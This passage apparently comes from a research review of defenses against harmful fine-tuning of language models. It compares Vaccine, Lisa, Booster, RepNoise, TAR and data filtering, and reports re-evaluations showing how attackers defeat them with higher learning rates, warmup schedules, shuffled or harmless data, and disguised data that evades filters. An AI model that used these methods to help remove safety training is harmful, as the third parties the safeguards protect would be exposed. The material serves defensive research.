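In August 2024, shortly before Booster appeared, the same group reported in *Antidote* (Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2024) that earlier defenses fail under harsher training. They fine-tuned models on 5,000 examples, 20% of them harmful and the rest from GSM8K, for 20 epochs at several learning rates. Each cell gives the harmful score, followed by accuracy on the mathematics problems.

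| Learning rate | No defense | Vaccine | Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 70.3 / 14.0 | 66.0 / 10.9 | 55.0 / 5.7 |
| 0.00001 | 80.1 / 23.1 | 79.4 / 25.5 | 64.4 / 13.6 |
| 0.0001 | 77.8 / 21.9 | 80.6 / 24.2 | 73.2 / 21.9 |
| 0.001 | 79.8 / 23.3 | 77.5 / 25.8 | 77.3 / 24.7 |

Lisa protected the model mainly when the model was learning little. At the usual learning rate of 0.00001, Lisa's harmful score was about 16 points below that of ordinary training, but its accuracy was almost 10 points lower too. At 0.0001, it matched ordinary training on accuracy, but its safety advantage shrank to less than 5 points. Training for more epochs had the same effect. At a rate of 0.0001, going from five epochs to ten raised Lisa's accuracy from 4.5% to 21.7% and its harmful score from 54.8 to 71.5.

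Huang and colleagues conclude that the defenses need gentle training settings, but customers need stronger ones for good accuracy. Their figures support this for Lisa. Vaccine seems to have a different problem, because ordinary training reached its full accuracy at a learning rate as low as 0.00001, and Vaccine gave almost no protection even at that rate. The 1,000 harmful examples in the dataset were probably enough to overwhelm Vaccine at any useful learning rate.

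Antidote, a proposed remedy, runs after fine-tuning and deletes the weights that matter most for harmful answers. At the highest learning rate, it lowered the harmful score to 68.8, so the model still answered about two-thirds of the harmful questions unsafely.

### Re-tests by other groups

Later researchers have used the three methods as standard baselines, which provides some independent evidence. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) tested all three on three models and three tasks. They used 1,000 examples, 20% of them harmful, and averaged each result over three runs. For Llama2-7B on SST2, the harmful score was 36.3 with no defense, 44.2 with Vaccine, 22.9 with Lisa and 14.3 with Booster.

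These scores are well below those in the Booster paper for the same task and ratio, but the proportional reductions are close. In both tests, Booster cut the harmful score by about 60% and Lisa by about 37%. Both methods beat ordinary training in all nine combinations of model and task. Of the three defenses, Booster did best in seven combinations and Lisa in the other two, both on GSM8K. Vaccine was worse than no defense in six of the nine. Nguyen and colleagues were promoting a rival method, which beat Booster in eight combinations, so they had no reason to flatter the older methods and may have had less reason to tune them carefully.

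Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla (2025), in *SafeTuneBed*, compared Vaccine and Lisa, but not Booster, on Llama-2-7B-chat, which Meta had already aligned. They counted an attack as successful if the reply contained no refusal keyword. After fine-tuning on Alpaca with 30% harmful data, the success rate was 18.6% for Lisa and 38.5% for both Vaccine and ordinary training.

When the training data was purely harmless, however, Lisa did worse on some tasks than no defense at all. Its attack success rate reached 39%, while the other two methods stayed between 12% and 25%. Hossain and colleagues do not explain this, but Lisa's alignment data may be the cause. If the safe answers in that data are often harmless replies without an explicit refusal, training on them could weaken the refusals Meta had taught the model, and a keyword test would count the new replies as failures. Most customers upload harmless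 data, so a provider would want to rule out this effect before applying Lisa to everyone.

In the ten-prompt test by Akram and colleagues, every model refused all the harmful prompts before the attack, but afterward the one with Vaccine refused 30% and the one with Booster 50%. A safety check before the attack would have found no difference between the two. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes a new search for the best settings, which selected ρ = 20 for Vaccine, compared with 5 in the Booster paper. For Booster, the search selected a simulated step one-fifth of the original size and twice the original penalty weight. A provider therefore cannot simply copy the published values.

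### What the defenses cost

In the Booster paper's tests, ordinary safety alignment took 0.54 hours, compared with 1.06 hours for Vaccine and 1.86 for Booster. The provider aligns the model once, and each customer's fine-tuning run still takes 0.10 hours. Booster also needed about 8.5 GB more memory during alignment.

Huang and colleagues found that Lisa made each step of the customer's run take 8.3% longer and used 3.1 GB more memory. On a run of 0.10 hours, the extra time is about 30 seconds. Lisa's extra time would therefore equal Booster's additional 1.32 hours of alignment after roughly 160 requests. A busy service would soon pass that number, and Booster would then add less time overall than Lisa.

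None of these amounts is large, but the alignment runs were tiny. Tripling the cost of a full commercial alignment would be a much bigger decision for a provider than adding an hour on one machine. Commercial alignment also usually combines the supervised training used in these tests with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model trains on people's judgments of its answers. The Vaccine and Lisa papers list as a limitation that their defenses extend poorly to that method.

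### Filters in practice

OpenAI and Google have adopted a simpler measure. They screen customers' datasets with moderation models and remove harmful examples before training, according to the survey by Huang and colleagues. The survey reports that the BeaverTails moderation model missed 7.71% of harmful examples and wrongly flagged 3.64% of harmless ones, but it gives no error rates for the commercial filters. In a dataset of 1,000 examples, 100 of them harmful, a filter with BeaverTails' error rates would let about 8 harmful examples through and discard about 33 harmless ones. Eight is close to the ten harmful examples Qi and colleagues used to break GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards, although they did not mix theirs with harmless data.

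Filtering compares well with the more elaborate defenses. The Lisa paper tested it on datasets of 5,000 examples, of which 10% to 100% were harmful. The average harmful score was 45.9 with no defense, 39.9 with Lisa, 39.1 with the filter and 34.2 with both. The model scored about the same as this last figure when trained on alignment data alone, so the combination removed nearly all the damage the customer's data could do.

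That test probably favors the filter, because the same moderation model screened the data and graded the answers. If the model misses some kind of harmful example, it may also miss the harmful answers that the example teaches. Customers can also disguise harmful data to get it past a filter, as several attacks in the survey did. Lisa and Booster could still help against data that gets through, but their tests used openly harmful data and do not show how well they would handle disguised data.

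## Whether the protection carries over to downloadable models

Lisa, data filters and caps on training length depend on the provider controlling the customer's fine-tuning. Someone who downloads the weights controls the fine-tuning themselves. In their survey, Huang and colleagues compare who controls each stage in these two settings.

| Stage | Hosted fine-tuning | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
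| Safety alignment | Provider | Developer |
| Fine-tuning | User supplies the data, provider runs the training | User |
| Deployment | Provider | User |
| Inference (putting questions to the model) | User | User |

The developer of a downloadable model therefore controls only the safety alignment, which ends before release. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) notes that access rules and checks on a model's inputs and outputs do not constrain people who have the weights.

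### Which of the three defenses could still work

Lisa cannot protect a downloaded model against a hostile user, because whoever runs the fine-tuning can leave Lisa out. A careful user could apply it, but would need an alignment dataset and a reason to make the effort.

Unlike Lisa, Vaccine and Booster could be used during safety alignment, before the developer publishes the weights, and the resulting weights run like any others. But Huang and colleagues designed and tested both methods for fine-tuning runs in which the provider fixes the settings and most of the data is harmless. Someone who downloads the model can raise the learning rate, train for longer, update all the weights instead of using LoRA, and train only on harmful examples.

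Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, tested Vaccine under conditions closer to these. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on purely harmful examples, at learning rates three to eight times the usual rate in Huang's tests. A classifier then scored the answers from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). The table also includes RepNoise, the researchers' own method.

| Learning rate | Harmful examples | No defense | Vaccine | RepNoise |
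|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00003 | 1,000 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| 0.00003 | 10,000 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| 0.00006 | 1,000 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.00006 | 10,000 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.13 |
| 0.00008 | 1,000 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.11 |
| 0.00008 | 10,000 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.12 |

Vaccine helped only against the weakest attack, and raising its ρ from 1 to 10 made almost no difference. The test may slightly understate Vaccine's benefit, since Meta had already aligned this model and Huang and colleagues designed Vaccine for use during the original alignment. Still, doubling the learning rate removed nearly all the benefit it did show.

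Booster appeared a few months later, so that comparison leaves it out, but there is a theoretical reason to expect trouble. Booster makes the harmful loss less steep. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) argue that simply flattening the loss is unlikely to stop an attacker, because training on a flatter loss stays stable at higher learning rates. A provider that hosts the model can keep the learning rate low, but someone who downloads the model can raise it. They allow that a more selective kind of flattening might give some resistance.

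### Why Huang and colleagues set this case aside

The survey gives two reasons for studying hosted services instead. First, Huang and colleagues argue that if users fine-tune a model on their own data and deploy it themselves, the company that released it is not clearly responsible for its output. Second, they question why anyone would attack their own model. Their deliberate attacker is a customer who uploads harmful data to frame the provider, which may face legal consequences because the harmful answers come from its servers, whereas a person running a private copy has no provider to frame.

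The attackers who worry Chan and colleagues have a simpler motive. They want the model's help. A group planning a chemical attack gains from removing the safeguards from its own copy, and the third parties it might injure are no safer if the developer is not liable.

The law is also less clear than this reason suggests. An appendix to the survey assigns the publisher "partial liability" for having pretrained the model on unfiltered harmful data. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) goes further, arguing that existing American-style tort law requires developers to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, and that releasing a model which criminals can easily customize may not meet that requirement. Courts might not accept this argument, but it gives developers a reason to care about copies they no longer control.

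The survey's other reason is that defense looks very hard when users control the whole process, since they can train more aggressively. Huang and colleagues describe themselves as "pessimistic" about it. This is a sound reason to work on an easier problem first, but in giving it, Huang and colleagues concede Chan and colleagues' main point about downloadable models, that nobody can enforce limits on how people fine-tune them.

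Even if the three defenses worked perfectly, they would protect only the model's refusals. Chan and colleagues also worry about fine-tuning that adds abilities the model lacked. The training data for that might resemble an ordinary chemistry textbook, with no harmful questions or answers, and would look nothing like the attacks that Booster simulates. A model trained on it could still refuse blunt requests while giving much better help to someone who phrased them innocently.

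### Two attempts at tamper resistance

Other researchers designed RepNoise and TAR, two alignment-stage defenses from 2024, for the harder case in which the attacker holds the weights.

RepNoise starts from the idea that ordinary safety training leaves harmful knowledge in place and teaches the model to route around it. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* describes such training as a thin "wrapper" that later fine-tuning can remove. RepNoise tries to destroy what lies under the wrapper by minimizing

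*s*(*w*) + *a* *n*(*w*) − *b* *h*(*w*)

Here *s* is the loss on harmless text, which training lowers to keep the model useful, and *h* is the harmful loss, which training raises because it has a minus sign. The term *n* measures how far the model's internal activations on harmful text are from random noise. The constants *a* and *b* set the balance between the three terms.

Rosati and colleagues added the noise term because raising the harmful loss alone mostly changed the last few layers. When they applied RepNoise with the first ten layers frozen, the weakest attack brought the harmfulness score to 0.73, compared with 0.08 when RepNoise could change every layer. The method barely affected general ability, with accuracy on a broad knowledge test falling from 46% to 45%. But the paper reports that higher learning rates and more data can still defeat it, and that it failed against harmful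 questions from a different dataset.

TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, rehearses the attack. It first applies an ordinary safeguard, then repeatedly simulates fine-tuning attacks of up to 64 steps and adjusts the original weights so that the attacked model still does badly. If *T* is low when the attacked model remains ignorant, and *R* is low when the model remains useful, TAR minimizes

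λ₁ × average of *T*(attack(*w*)) + λ₂ *R*(*w*)

Unlike Booster, TAR evaluates the model only after the simulated attack, and its simulated attacks are much longer. Both methods use the shortcut of treating the attack as a fixed shift in the weights. Tamirisa and colleagues found that directly maximizing the harmful loss worked poorly, because the loss rose sharply for the first few steps of an attack and then fell. To restrict dangerous knowledge, they maximize the model's uncertainty about the next word instead.

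TAR was tested on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of expert knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, on which guessing scores 25%. On the biology questions, the undefended Llama-3-8B model scored 70.5%. TAR lowered this to 28.1%, and the average after 26 different fine-tuning attacks was only 35.2%. The best earlier method tested averaged 61.3% after the attacks.

This protection lowered accuracy on unrelated subjects from 67.3% to 54.7%. TAR also did far less for refusals, the behavior that Vaccine, Lisa and Booster protect. After tampering, harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time against models trained with TAR, compared with 72.5% against models with ordinary refusal training.

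### The dispute over durability

In December 2024, a group from Princeton and Google challenged both results. Some of its members had broken GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards the year before. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) re-ran the original attacks on the models the two teams had released.

The RepNoise test code presented the attack data in the same order every time. Qi, Wei and colleagues shuffled the data and ran each attack five times. At the two higher learning rates, the worst run left the model almost as harmful as one with no defense. They also found that 75.3% of the test examples appeared in the data used to train and attack the model.

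TAR had a similar problem. Its paper reported that three attacks failed or only partly succeeded, but over five runs each, all three brought the biology score above 60% at least once. An attacker can keep trying until something works, so the worst run matters more than the average the paper reported.

The re-evaluation also suggests why TAR had seemed to work. The first steps of an attack produced very large gradients, which probably changed the weights so much that the model stopped working properly. Raising the learning rate over 100 steps instead of 30, then letting it decay, avoided this problem and made the attack succeed consistently. These are routine adjustments that a competent attacker would probably try.

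Harmless data could also undo both methods, which is more worrying. Training the TAR model on text it was meant to retain largely restored its score on the biology questions. A hundred harmless examples brought back much of the RepNoise model's harmful behavior. Neither dataset contained the supposedly missing information, so it must still have been in the models. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) likewise conclude in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that safeguards remain vulnerable if they suppress harmful answers but leave the knowledge in place.

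In their survey, Huang and colleagues call the claims in this re-evaluation "very controversial" but do not say what is wrong with them. Tamirisa and colleagues, whose work the re-evaluation criticized, report in a revised version of their paper that a bug in a software library had limited their tests to data orders already used in TAR's training. After fixing it, they too found that results varied at 1,000 steps. They maintain that the protection holds across different data orders for 500 steps in nearly all their attacks, whereas they originally claimed up to 5,000.

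RepNoise's lead author, Domenic Rosati, now agrees with the critics. In a 2026 paper with Zeng and others, he cites the re-evaluation and writes that existing methods "fail under systematic evaluation". In the paper's tests on Llama-3.1-8B at a learning rate of 0.000005, an attack took 40 steps to bring the RepNoise model to 63% on the biology questions and about 126 steps to bring the TAR model to 61%. At a fifth of that learning rate, the TAR model was still at 31% after 510 steps. TAR does slow attackers down, but mainly those who use a very low learning rate.

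The same paper proves a limit on a broad class of defenses that work by slowing training. An attacker who knows enough about the defense can restore the original training speed by making the model larger, and the extra size needed grows only linearly. Rosati and colleagues conclude that future defenses will have to work differently.

Both teams accept that their defenses can break and now disagree only about how much work an attack takes. Better measurement would help settle this. *TamperTest*, a framework for comparing models, tracks safety and general ability throughout a fine-tuning attack instead of only before and after.

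Defenses that fail against a determined attacker may still be useful. Qi, Wei and colleagues distinguish between stopping an adversary and stopping ordinary users from removing safeguards by accident. Building Vaccine or Booster into released weights might help prevent such accidents, since a company adapting a model for customer service could well choose settings close to those in Huang's tests. But the central argument of Chan and colleagues concerns people who want to do harm.

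### Removing dangerous material before training

The re-evaluation points instead to keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. Chan and colleagues had already suggested removing information about chemical synthesis from training datasets. Huang and colleagues trace the problem to pretraining, where models learn the harmful material that safety alignment later suppresses. Without that material in the training data, an attacker would have to find it and teach it to the model, which takes far more than the few examples needed to remove a refusal.

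*Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering pretraining data builds tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight models, in tests that included 10,000 steps of fine-tuning. TAR claims consistent protection only up to 500 steps. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, estimates that those 10,000 steps cost only about $200, so 500 steps would cost about $10. The models tested were small, and the post's author knew of no rigorous study of how the cost of an attack changes with model size.

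Filtering may work less well against hacking, which draws on programming and general problem-solving skills that developers want to keep. Making a pathogen or a nerve agent depends more on particular facts and procedures. Even there, filtering can't stop a user who has the missing documents from pasting them into a prompt.

Filtering has to happen before the most expensive stage of training, so a gap that the developer discovers later is expensive to fix. Vaccine and Booster need only a new round of safety alignment, but neither kind of fix reaches copies that people have already downloaded.

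### Hosted services that hand over control

Some services fall between the two columns of the survey's table. Tinker, which the American company Thinking Machines Lab launched in October 2025, fine-tunes open-weight models on the company's computers. But customers write the training procedure themselves, including the loss and the learning rate, and can download the trained weights.

A provider that lets customers write their own training loop gives up much of the control that the three defenses rely on. A customer can omit Lisa's alignment steps, and can choose settings harsh enough to overwhelm Vaccine or Booster. The provider can still screen data and close accounts while the training runs on its machines, but it can't withdraw weights that a customer has already exported.

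Tinker's base models were already public, so the service does not release any new ability. But it does remove the need to own and manage hardware, which lowers the barrier that Tse and colleagues expected to limit the risk to well-resourced actors.
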